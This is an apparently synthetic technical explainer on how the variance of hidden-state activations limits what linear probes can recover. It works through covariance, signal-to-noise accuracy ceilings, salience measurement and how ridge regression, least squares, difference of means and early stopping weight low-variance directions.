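# Feature salience and linear probes: how activation variance limits what a probe can recover

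## Hidden states, their covariance and linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. For each token it reads, a language model computes a vector of activations at every layer, often thousands of numbers long, called the token's hidden state. To build a probe, a researcher keeps the network fixed, collects hidden states for inputs with known labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum tracks the label.

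The property is called a feature, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* as a function from texts to numbers, such as whether a text is a question or whether it is about dogs. Its value depends only on the text, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it. A linear probe is a vector whose inner product with the hidden state is close to the feature's value. In practice, people add a constant to the inner product, and for a yes/no feature they check only whether the result is above a threshold.

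Researchers use probes mainly to find out what information a layer holds, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a speech model raises privacy concerns if it retains the speaker's identity, which a probe can detect. Researchers keep the probe linear because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the layer. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider avoiding this problem the main practical advantage of shallow probes.

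Low probe accuracy doesn't always mean that the layer lacks the feature or encodes it nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it was "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer.

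In that case, the researchers had started with the wrong feature. A probe can also fail on the right feature if that feature accounts for very little of the variation in the hidden states. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on strings of 32 bits to output both the value of one bit and whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned to output both features perfectly on held-out inputs. Yet in the last hidden layer, the easy single-bit feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard sum feature only around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The network's output is a linear readout of that layer, so a perfect linear readout of the 5% feature must exist. Whether someone with a few hundred labels would find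 it depends on how the hidden states spread out.

### Covariance in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two activations per hidden state, and their covariance matrix over a large dataset has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The 5s are the variances of the two activations. The 4s are their covariance, which is positive because when one activation is above its average, the other usually is too. On a plot, the hidden states form a long ellipse tilted at 45 degrees.

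The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, called the principal directions, point along the axes of the ellipse, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each axis. Here the long axis runs along (1, 1)/√2 with variance 9, and the short axis runs along (1, −1)/√2 with variance 1. The eigenvalues in descending order form the eigenspectrum, and their sum is the total variance, here 10. The variance along any unit direction v is vᵀΣv.

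Whitening rescales the cloud until it is round, with unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Here, that means dividing the coordinate along the long axis by 3 and leaving the short one unchanged. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) derives the general method, which is to find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and apply its inverse to the data. Many such matrices exist, and they differ by a rotation. PCA whitening leaves the data in the coordinates of the principal directions, while ZCA whitening rotates it back to the original axes.

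In this example, a yes/no feature lies along the short axis, (1, −1)/√2. It moves the hidden state by 0.8 in one direction for half the inputs and by 0.8 in the opposite direction for the other half, which produces a signal variance of 0.64. The remaining 0.36 of the variance on that axis is noise, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the noise follows a normal distribution, using either activation alone classifies 60.3% of inputs correctly. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the large variation they share, and accuracy rises to 90.9%. The feature accounts for 6.4% of the total variance.

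### Signal, noise and the accuracy ceiling

The same picture works in any number of dimensions. Write the hidden state as

h = μ + a·y·u + noise

where μ is the mean hidden state, y is +1 or −1 according to the feature, u is a unit direction and a is the signal amplitude. The noise has mean zero and covariance matrix N, with variance s² along u. "Noise" here means everything that varies while y stays fixed. Much of it will be other features, some of which may matter a great deal to the network's output. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use much the same decomposition for vision models: a mean, a part linear in the factors of interest, and a residual uncorrelated with them.

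How well can a linear probe do? A probe with weights w computes the score wᵀ(h − μ) and guesses +1 when the score is positive. For inputs with y = +1, the score has mean a·wᵀu and variance wᵀNw. With normal noise and equally common classes, the probe is right with probability

Φ( a·wᵀu / √(wᵀNw) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the fraction inside Φ cannot exceed a·√(uᵀN⁻¹u), and weights proportional to N⁻¹u reach that bound. Now assume that u is an eigenvector of N. Then N⁻¹u is simply u/s², the best probe points along u itself, and the best possible accuracy is Φ(a/s).

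This agrees with the classical result that *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Cai and Zhang, 2018) starts from. For two normal classes with the same covariance, the lowest error any classifier can achieve, linear or not, is Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the distance between the class means in units of noise. The means here are 2a apart, so Δ = 2a/s. Within this model, a nonlinear probe therefore cannot do better than the best linear probe.

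Three cases show what the formula does:

| Signal amplitude a | Noise s | Total variance along u (a² + s²) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.01 | 54.0% |

Cutting the variance along a direction u by a factor of 100 does not reduce a probe's accuracy if signal and noise shrink in proportion. If only the signal shrinks, u still has plenty of variance, but the probe does barely better than chance.

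The eigenvector assumption keeps the formula simple, and dropping it can only raise the ceiling. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that for any covariance matrix N, the product (uᵀNu)(uᵀN⁻¹u) is at least 1, with equality only if u is an eigenvector. So if noise along u correlates with noise in other directions, a probe can use those directions to cancel some of it. Suppose the noise is the same as in the two-activation example, but the feature shifts only the first activation, again by 0.8. Reading that activation alone gives 64.4% accuracy. The best probe subtracts about 0.92 times the second activation from the first, and gets 83.2%.

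The best weights then no longer point along the feature's own direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) illustrates this with a second feature at an oblique angle to the one of interest. Garg and colleagues distinguish the representation vector, which a feature adds to the hidden state, from the probe vector, which is used to read the feature back.

### Why rescaling cannot move the ceiling

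Multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix B doesn't change which accuracies a linear probe can reach, including the best one. For any probe w on the old hidden states, the probe (B⁻¹)ᵀw gives every input the same score on the new ones, and every probe on the new hidden states has a matching probe on the old ones. Lee and Kondor make this argument for any invertible linear map plus a shift, and *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) states the equivalent result for the lowest loss a linear probe can reach.

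Multiplying a coordinate with signal a = 1 and noise s = 1 by 0.1 gives a = 0.1, s = 0.1, and a probe can undo this with a weight ten times as large. No rescaling turns a = 0.1, s = 1 into either of these cases, because rescaling a direction changes its signal and noise by the same factor. A probe can undo a map this way only if the map is invertible. Keeping only the top principal directions is not invertible and can remove a feature entirely.

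Variance can get very low before it limits accuracy. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The target was the probability that an ideal observer would assign to each state. They used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error. A probe fitted without any penalty on its weights reached a mean squared error of about 0.0001, reading directions along which the activations had a variance of roughly 0.00000001. A penalised probe read directions with a variance of about 5, and its error was some forty times larger. (The low-variance directions were accurate but not important to the network: changing the hidden states along them barely moved its output.)

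### How low variance does its damage

Low variance does not by itself lower the best performance a linear probe can reach, so it reduces what a probe recovers only when the noise does not shrink along with the signal, there are too few examples, or the fitting method favours high-variance directions.

Noise need not shrink with the signal, and some noise, such as numerical rounding error, has a minimum size. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, stores a number near 100 only to the nearest 0.5, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 0.14. If a feature with a = 0.1 is spread over many activations near 100, rounding alone would limit the best accuracy to roughly 76%. Multiplying the stored values by ten afterwards does not help, because it multiplies the errors as well.

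A shortage of examples does not by itself hurt low-variance features more than others. Ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error with no penalty, makes the same predictions however the hidden states are rescaled, as long as the examples outnumber the activations and the activations are not redundant. The number of examples it needs depends on a/s and the number of activations, not on a alone. But there are often fewer examples than activations, because hidden states can have thousands of activations and labels are expensive. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly, and standard software returns the shortest one. Short weight vectors are bad at reading low-variance directions, because a signal a tenth the size needs a weight ten times as large. The number of labels needed also depends on the rest of the eigenspectrum.

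Many fitting methods have the same preference built in, even with plenty of data. Ridge regression adds a cost on the squared size of the weights. Emneby and colleagues write out the weight it gives to each principal direction:

weight = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Here c is the covariance between the coordinate and the target in the training data, σ² is the variance along the direction, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. With λ/n = 0.1, the feature with a = 1 and s = 1 keeps about 95% of its unpenalised weight, while the one with a = 0.1 and s = 0.1 keeps about 17%, although both have the same ceiling. This would not matter if the weak feature were alone in the hidden state, since shrinking a score does not change its sign. But high-variance directions that correlate with the labels by chance in the sample keep nearly all of their weight, and their contribution to the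 score outweighs the weak feature's.

Gradient descent has a similar bias even without an explicit penalty. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that, in the linear case, gradient descent converges first along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. If training stops early, a probe may have learned little along the directions with small eigenvalues.

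### Two meanings of salience

Writers on probing often call a feature "salient" when it shows up strongly in the hidden states. Some measure this by the variance that the feature itself produces, and others by all the variance along a direction, whatever its cause. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) does not distinguish the two when it defines a salient feature as a direction with high variance in the data. In the model above, the feature contributes a variance of a², while the total variance along the direction is a² + s². With a = 0.1 and s = 1, the total is 1.01, and the feature is responsible for less than 1% of it.

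From here on, salience means the share of the hidden states' total variance that the feature accounts for, which is a² divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues of Σ. Lampinen and colleagues measure this quantity as "representation variance explained". Rescaling the activations can change the salience but not the accuracy ceiling. Whitening the two-activation example raises the feature's salience from 6.4% to 32%, while the best accuracy stays at 90.9%.

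## Measuring how much variance a feature has

When a probe fails, researchers can use the same labelled hidden states to check whether low salience is a likely cause. They can measure the feature's salience, its place in the eigenspectrum, and the signal and noise along each principal direction. Only the comparison of signal with noise is relevant to the best accuracy a probe could reach.

### Activations and their eigenspectrum

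Measuring a feature's variance starts with collecting hidden states at one layer and one token position, such as the last token of each film review, from inputs like those the probe will handle. The inputs matter because variance depends on the dataset as well as the network. For example, whether a text is in French explains a lot of variance in a multilingual dataset and none in an English-only one.

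The next step is to subtract the mean hidden state. Otherwise a large constant vector shared by every input counts as variation in the covariance matrix, and often becomes the first principal direction. Skipping this step may hurt probes too. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) trained logistic probes with a ridge penalty on uncentred activations. Mean accuracy was above 99% on Llama-3.2-3B, but on Gemma-2-9B the probes for 21 of 26 concepts scored exactly at chance. The researchers suspect that the uncentred inputs interacted badly with the model's normalisation.

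Dividing the squared singular values of the centred data by n − 1 gives the eigenspectrum. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², is a common way to summarise the eigenvalues λ in one number. It equals the number of activations when all directions have the same variance, and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. The two-activation cloud with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has a participation ratio of 100/82, or about 1.2.

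### The variance a feature explains

Next, regress the activations on the feature. This is a probe run backwards: the feature's value is the input, and the regression predicts every activation from it. The variance explained is

R² = 1 − (squared distance from hidden states to predictions) / (squared distance from hidden states to their mean)

with both distances summed over examples. For a yes/no feature, the best prediction is simply the mean hidden state of the example's class. If d is the difference between the two class means, p is the fraction of positive examples and Σ is the activation covariance, then

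salience = p(1 − p)‖d‖² / (sum of the eigenvalues of Σ)

In the first two-activation example, the class means are 1.6 apart and the classes are equally common, so the numerator is 0.64 and the salience is 6.4%, as before. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for balanced classes but 0.09 when a tenth of the examples are positive, so a feature that rare has about a third of the salience of a balanced one with the same distance between class means. Reports of salience should therefore include the class balance.

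An ordinary probe regresses the feature on the activations, so its R² is a different quantity. In the same example, the feature explains 6.4% of the variance in the activations, while the activations explain 64% of the variance in the feature. Published work calls both quantities R².

Lampinen and colleagues computed the class means on one set of examples and the R² on another, which is important for weak features. Even a meaningless label explains about 1/n of the variance in the n examples used to compute the means. With 200 examples, that is 0.5%, so a feature with a true salience of 0.1% would look several times stronger than it is. On held-out examples, the R² of a meaningless label is around zero and can be negative.

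### Where the feature lies in the spectrum

The salience is a single total. To see how it spreads over the eigenspectrum, project d onto each principal direction vᵢ and compute the share of its squared length that falls there:

Eᵢ = (dᵀvᵢ)² / ‖d‖²

The shares add up to 1. Acharya and colleagues sum them from the highest-variance direction downwards and plot the running total against the running total of variance, which allows comparisons between models of different widths. They summarise the curve by its Gini deviation, the signed area between it and the diagonal. A negative value means the feature is weighted towards low-variance directions. In image classifiers, by contrast, the class signal tends to lie in the highest-variance directions.

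Random directions are a better baseline than the diagonal. On average, a random direction has an equal share of its squared length on every principal direction, regardless of how much variance each one has. In the two-activation cloud, an average of half the squared length is on the long axis, which has 90% of the variance. The average curve for random directions therefore runs well below the diagonal, with a Gini deviation of −0.20. A feature lying exactly on the short axis scores −0.45, which should be compared with that −0.20. A measurement on a real model therefore needs a set of random directions projected onto the same eigenvectors.

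### Signal against noise

Finally, split the variance along each principal direction. The signal variance is p(1 − p)(dᵀvᵢ)², and the noise variance is whatever remains of the eigenvalue λᵢ. Take the second two-activation example, in which the feature shifts only the first activation:

| Principal direction | Total variance | Signal variance | Noise variance | Signal as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
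| Long axis | 9.33 | 0.34 | 8.99 | 3.7% |
| Short axis | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 44.3% |

More than half of the class-mean difference lies along the long axis, but almost all of the usable signal is on the short axis. Someone who looked only at the projections of d, or kept only the leading component, would choose the wrong axis.

Because the principal coordinates are uncorrelated over the dataset, the shares in the last column add up to the R² of the best linear prediction of the feature, which is 48% here. With normal noise and equally common classes, the best accuracy is Φ(√(R²/(1 − R²))). This gives 83.2%, which matches the best probe's accuracy when computed directly.

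Estimating this sum on real data takes far more examples than estimating the salience, because the sum divides by small eigenvalues that are hard to estimate. A random label fitted and scored on the same examples gets an R² of about the number of activations divided by the number of examples. With 4,000 activations and 20,000 examples, a label with no signal gets an R² of about 20%. A probe's held-out R² is a safer estimate of the total, and the table can still show which of the well-estimated directions contain signal.

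### Outliers, small samples and correlated features

In many transformers, a few coordinates have far more variance than the rest. If 999 of 1,000 coordinates have a variance of 1 and the last has a variance of 10,000, a feature that explains 10% of the variance in the 999 explains only 0.9% of the total. Yet if the outlier is unrelated to the feature and to the other noise, the best accuracy a probe can reach is the same with or without it. Deleting such coordinates is risky because some of them encode structured content, as Acharya and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work. Computing the feature's salience with and without them shows how much they affect it.

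Even without outliers, a small sample tends to make the largest estimated eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small. If every direction has a true variance of 1 and there are four times as many examples as activation dimensions, random matrix theory puts the sample eigenvalues between about 0.25 and 2.25, so equal variances can appear to differ ninefold. With fewer examples than dimensions, some eigenvalues are exactly zero even if the true variance is nonzero in every direction.

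The participation ratio has the same problem. For 1,000 uncorrelated activations of equal variance, the true value is 1,000, but 100 examples give an estimate of about 91. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) derives the bias of this kind of estimate and includes experiments on Llama 3 hidden states for text in nine languages. Part of the bias remains even if the numerator and denominator are each unbiased, because it comes from the variance of the denominator and the covariance between the two.

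Correlated features cause a different error, because regressing on one feature also picks up variance that comes from features correlated with it. Suppose feature A explains 20% of the variance, and feature B has a correlation of 0.5 with A but no effect of its own on the activations. Regressing the activations on B alone still gives an R² of 5%. Lampinen and colleagues mostly avoided this error by making their features statistically independent. In one set of experiments on strings of brackets, some features correlated with string length, and controlling for length changed the figures. With natural text, the best available remedy is to regress on all known features together and measure each one by the R² lost when it is left out, though this doesn't correct for correlated features that nobody has labelled.

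### High scores from a few dominant directions

An R² over all activations is an average weighted by variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine it. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) encountered this problem in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, when they tested whether image embeddings are sums of vectors, one for each attribute value, such as "red" or "square". They estimated each vector by averaging the embeddings of all images that share the value, then computed how much of the variance the sums reproduce.

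They show the problem with three made-up two-dimensional datasets, each with two concepts. In the first, every embedding is an exact sum of parts, and R² is 1 whether or not they whiten the data. In the second, the embeddings are only partly additive, but the first concept's component is larger than the noise. R² is 0.813 before whitening and 0.509 after. In the third, the embeddings contain no information about the second concept, yet R² is still 0.991 before whitening. It falls to 0.564 after.

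The third case would arise if one of two directions had 99% of the variance and the sums reproduced it perfectly but reproduced nothing along the other. The raw R² would then be 0.99. Whitening gives the two directions equal weight, so the score would fall to 0.5.

None of these numbers come from a trained network. For real image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, Uselis and colleagues report only whitened scores, which range from 0.4 to 0.6 against a random baseline of 0.12 to 0.42. They first project the embeddings onto the concept probes' directions so that unrelated information doesn't affect the scores.

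That projection matters because whitening every dimension would introduce its own error. Lampinen and colleagues argue in *Representation biases* that ignoring variance is also a large bias, since many directions contain only noise. Their network with one easy and one hard output can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer, but a whitened score over the whole layer would weight every other dimension just as heavily. Reporting both the raw and whitened scores is more informative than reporting either alone, and a large gap between them means that the raw score depends on a few directions.

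### Easy features explain more variance than hard ones

The most thorough measurements of salience come from Lampinen and colleagues. Besides the bit-string network with one easy and one hard feature, they trained many networks to compute several independent features at once, with a separate output for each. Unless they note otherwise, test accuracy was above 95% for every feature and often 100%. Every feature therefore plays the same role in the network, so differences in salience can't be explained by one feature mattering more to the output.

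In the bit-string network, a linear probe could read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy even before training. In one run, the hard feature, the parity of four bits, took more than forty times as long as the easy one to reach perfect test accuracy. The easy feature's variance kept growing after the network had learned it, and grew especially fast while the network was learning the hard feature.

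The order in which a network learns features accounts for part of the gap in variance between easy and hard ones. Training a network on the hard feature first and adding the easy one later shrank the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

The rest of the gap has to do with the many ways to compute a nonlinear feature. For example, a network can compute "X or Y but not both" as "X or Y, and not both X and Y", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods leave different intermediate results in the hidden layer, and a regression on the final answer misses much of that variance. The researchers therefore also regressed the activations on every possible pattern of the relevant bits, which captures any function of those bits. The gap vanished when they used this broader measure on networks that had learned the hard feature first, but neither change was enough by itself.

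A feature's prevalence also affects how much variance it explains. In datasets with two easy and two hard features, one of each kind was present in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, although the networks computed all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that rare features in effect receive fewer training updates, so the network learns them later. However, some of the difference is arithmetic, because with class means equally far apart, the factor p(1 − p), where p is prevalence, would alone give the rare feature about 36% of the common one's variance.

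The variance a feature explains also depends on the other features in the network. In networks trained on four features of mixed difficulty, adding easy features reduced the variance that the harder ones explained, and adding hard features increased the share that the easy ones explained.

To study output position, researchers trained transformers to read a string of letters and report eight of its features in an order that varied between datasets. Just before the output, features reported earlier generally explained more of the activation variance. Position had little effect in the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input. For sentences from a small English grammar, the number of possible answers also mattered. Near the output, the identity of the noun in a given role explained more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural, which has only two possible answers.

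These tendencies have exceptions. Image networks without residual connections favoured colour, the easiest feature, but ResNets favoured shape, which they were slowest to learn. When the images also contained distracting objects, the ResNets switched to favouring colour and texture. Small networks trained to convergence with dropout and the Adam optimiser had a slight bias towards the hard feature. Across networks trained on strings of brackets, how well a network had learned a feature did not clearly correlate with how much variance the feature explained. Difficulty and accuracy are therefore weak guides to a feature's salience, and anyone who needs to know it for a particular network has to measure it.

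### Consequences of low salience

Lampinen and colleagues then tested whether the low-variance directions affected the network's output. They took the difference between the hidden states that their regression predicted with and without a feature, and added multiples of it to the hidden states of the bit-string network. This flipped the network's output for that feature on every test input. It changed the output for the other feature only when the change along the hard direction was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change to flip, as one would expect when its class means are closer together.

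Reducing the hidden states to their top principal components was more damaging. With only two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept. In a network with one easy feature, the hard feature appeared on the third component. Each additional easy feature pushed it one component lower, to the sixth when there were four. Language models represent far more than five features, so a researcher who reduces hidden states to a handful of components before probing may well discard the feature of interest.

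Low salience also affects what new classifiers learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the frozen hidden states to predict a label that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were unreliable predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers increasingly favoured the easy one. Nonlinear classifiers behaved much like linear ones. So if the labels used to train a probe for a weak feature also correlate with a salient one, the probe will probably learn the salient one.

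All of these networks are small, and the tasks are artificial classification problems. Lampinen and colleagues cite concurrent work on ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that found broadly compatible patterns. They had no comparable measurements for large language models, where nobody knows the full list of features. In their later paper, they point out that intervening on the network doesn't fully solve that problem, because researchers usually choose which directions to test with tools such as regression and principal component analysis, which already favour high variance.

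### Which directions cross-entropy preserves

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses this objective to derive which directions a linear probe should be able to read. It assumes a fixed dictionary of interactions that the model could track and a hidden layer with few dimensions to hold them. Under these assumptions, training favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for predicting the next token.

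In the simplest case, where the interactions are orthogonal, a direction's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is. An interaction that is a tenth as common as another must be ten times as useful to rank equally. In the general case, the theory identifies a whitened subspace of interactions rather than individual named features, and this subspace is the same in any basis. The predicted directions were the most linearly readable ones in synthetic settings, in transformers trained for the purpose and in pretrained language models.

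The law fits the effect of prevalence that Lampinen and colleagues found, but it doesn't obviously explain the effect of difficulty. Their single-bit and parity features were equally common and each determined one output, yet their salience differed about tenfold. The theory is about which directions a probe can read, not how much variance they have, so this result doesn't contradict it.

### Word-level concepts in the unembedding spectrum

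Acharya and colleagues measured where features fall in the spectra of 17 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 27 word-level concepts, such as verb forms and translations between two languages, each defined by 4 to 228 word pairs. For each concept, they averaged the difference between the final-layer hidden states of the paired words and projected the result onto a set of eigenvectors, as described above.

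The eigenvectors, however, came from the unembedding matrix rather than the activation covariance. This matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of a row with the final hidden state gives that token's score. Acharya and colleagues averaged the outer product of each row with itself over a set of tokens, without subtracting the mean, and added a small ridge term. They call the result a covariance for short, and subtracting the mean made little difference.

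Apart from the ridge term, the "variance" of a direction in this matrix is the average squared change in token scores when the hidden state moves one unit along it. A low value means that this movement barely changes the scores. The matrix does not measure how much the hidden states themselves vary along the direction. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the activation covariance may have further structure.

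In all 17 models, the concept directions leaned towards the low end of this spectrum, with an average Gini deviation of −0.282 from the diagonal. Random directions also fall below the diagonal, but the concept directions leaned further towards the low end than random directions of the same length in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. The average gap was 0.082, so the random directions had an average deviation of about −0.20, roughly 70% of the figure for the concept directions.

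Subtracting paired words could bias the result because it cancels whatever the two words share, which may include high-variance components. To rule this out, Acharya and colleagues repeated the measurement with two methods that don't use subtraction. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features without labels, scored between −0.19 and −0.28, and linear probes on two models scored −0.17 and −0.19. Random vectors scored between −0.16 and −0.28 across the 17 models, so these results are weak evidence that concepts score lower than chance. The comparison with random directions in 13 models is stronger evidence. Adding 15 more categories of meaning, such as synonyms and young animals, left the average almost unchanged at −0.278.

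Acharya and colleagues got different results for the same concepts when they built the directions from the unembedding rows of the paired words instead of from hidden states. In four models, these directions leaned towards the high end of the spectrum, at about +0.07 on average, compared with −0.10 for random pairs of tokens. A concept therefore has no single position in the spectrum, and a reported position can be interpreted only if the vector and matrix used to compute it are known.

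Acharya and colleagues suggest that models encode syntax in high-variance directions and meaning in low-variance ones. The evidence is mixed. In six of eight models, the top tenth of directions by variance predicted the part of speech of English words better than the bottom tenth, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Two Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse, as did both models tested on Chinese. All the concepts come from pairs of words, so the results may not apply to concepts such as honesty or sarcasm.

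Directions at the low end can also affect the output. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes replacing a document's hidden-state component along those directions with that of another document chosen at random. The model then predicted the other document's top token in 48 to 66% of cases, compared with 22 to 40% for random replacements of the same length.

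## Choosing how to fit the probe

Researchers fit linear probes with ridge regression, least squares, logistic regression or a difference of means. Probes fit with these methods on the same hidden states can differ in accuracy by tens of percentage points, largely because the methods weight low-variance directions differently. These weights are easiest to work out in principal coordinates, the hidden state's coordinates along the principal directions. Emneby and colleagues call high-variance directions loud and low-variance ones quiet.

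### Ridge regression and least squares

Principal coordinates are uncorrelated over the training examples, so ridge regression splits into a separate problem for each direction. Take one direction, centre the data, and let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j and fⱼ its target value. With a penalty of strength λ, the weight w along that direction minimises

Σⱼ (w·zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σzⱼfⱼ / (Σzⱼ² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by n gives the formula from the first section:

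w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and σ² is the variance along the direction. So λ/n works as a rough cutoff on variance. A direction with a variance of exactly λ/n keeps half of its unpenalised weight. One with a hundred times that variance keeps 99%, and one with a hundredth of it keeps 1%.

Least squares is the case λ = 0, where the weight is c/σ². Its weakness is noise. Suppose a direction has no relationship with the target at all. In a sample of n examples, the covariance still won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is σ_v·σ_f/√n, where σ_v is the standard deviation along the direction and σ_f that of the target. Dividing by σ_v² gives the typical least-squares weight on a pure-noise direction:

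σ_f / (σ_v·√n)

With 100 examples and σ_f = 1, a noise direction with a standard deviation of 10 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 10. The weight vector may therefore point mostly along low-variance directions that contain no information about the feature.

Noise directions affect the probe's predictions less than they affect its direction. A direction's contribution to the score is its weight times its coordinate, and for a noise direction this has a spread of σ_f/√n, whatever σ_v is. As long as examples far outnumber activations, a low-variance noise direction harms held-out accuracy no more than a high-variance one, and the total harm depends on the number of noise directions. The inflated weights matter more to someone who uses the direction itself, for example to change the model's behaviour.

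Emneby and colleagues measured this on Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts and 4,096 activations to predict people's birth years. They computed the principal directions on half the prompts and the directions' covariances with birth year on the other half. For 120 of the 4,096 directions, the covariance was more than three standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce about 11, so roughly a hundred directions had a clear relationship with birth year and the rest looked like noise.

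The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The least-squares probe had a mean squared error of 0.05 in training and 0.38 on held-out prompts, while always guessing the average year would give an error of 1. A ridge probe had errors of 0.27 in training and 0.28 on held-out prompts. For least squares with 4,096 weights and 6,400 examples, textbook formulas predict a training error of 0.36 times the unpredictable part of the target, and a held-out error of that part divided by 0.36. If the unpredictable part is 0.14, the predicted errors are 0.05 and 0.39, close to the measured ones. If that estimate is right, least squares would overtake this ridge probe given enough labels. However, the ridge probe was at a disadvantage because the researchers chose its penalty for how well its direction worked in interventions on the model, not for accuracy.

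### Difference of means

When λ/n is much larger than every variance, the σ² in the denominator hardly matters, and each direction's weight becomes roughly proportional to its c. For a yes/no feature, c is proportional to the difference between the two class means along that direction. A ridge probe with a very large penalty therefore points roughly along the difference of means. This holds for any class balance, as long as the probe has an unpenalized constant term.

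A high-variance direction gets no weight if it has no covariance with the label, so a large penalty does not simply push the probe towards the directions with the most variance. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction that Emneby and colleagues selected had a variance of 3.83, while the top principal direction had a variance of 25,570.

However, the difference of means ignores the noise, which can reduce its accuracy in two ways. Chance covariance is proportional to σ_v, so a few high-variance noise directions can outweigh a low-variance feature. The method also can't use one direction to cancel noise in another. In the earlier two-activation example where the feature shifts only the first activation, the difference of means uses only that activation. Its accuracy stays at 64.4% no matter how many labels it gets, while least squares approaches 83.2%.

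### Early stopping

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, moves the weight along each direction towards its least-squares value at a rate proportional to the variance. If t is the step size times the number of steps, and the steps are small, the weight is

w(t) = (1 − e^(−tσ²)) · c/σ²

as Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, show for a general starting point.

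Early stopping shrinks the weights about as much as ridge does. Ridge multiplies the least-squares weight by σ²/(σ² + λ/n), and early stopping multiplies it by 1 − e^(−tσ²). In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved that when t = n/λ, the expected squared error in the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that under ridge. If both methods are optimally tuned and the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the ratio is at most 1.22.

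Plain gradient descent can take a very long time to learn low-variance directions. With a variance of 25,570 along the top direction, it needs a step size of around 1/25,570 to stay stable. A direction with a variance of 4 then takes about 6,400 steps to reach 63% of its final weight, and one with a variance of 0.02 takes about 1.3 million. A probe trained for a few thousand steps is therefore heavily regularised, even without an explicit penalty. These figures don't apply to optimisers that rescale their steps, such as Adam or L-BFGS.

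### A loud and a quiet direction

Suppose someone has 100 labelled examples, half of them positive, and the feature lies along a low-variance direction with signal amplitude 0.1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. The variance along this direction is 0.02, and the best possible accuracy is 84.1%. A second direction has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the feature, but in this sample it has a chance correlation of 0.1 with the labels, which is typical for 100 examples. The covariance with the labels is 0.1 along the first direction and 1 along the second.

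| Method | Weight on loud direction | Weight on quiet direction | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.0100 | 5.00 | 83.7% |
| Gradient descent stopped at t = 10 | 0.0100 | 0.91 | 74.9% |
| Ridge, λ/n = 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.83 | 73.9% |
| Ridge, λ/n = 1 | 0.0099 | 0.098 | 53.9% |
| Difference of means | 2 | 0.2 | 50.0% |

As in the first section, a moderate penalty shrinks the weight on the low-variance direction but barely changes the weight on the high-variance one.

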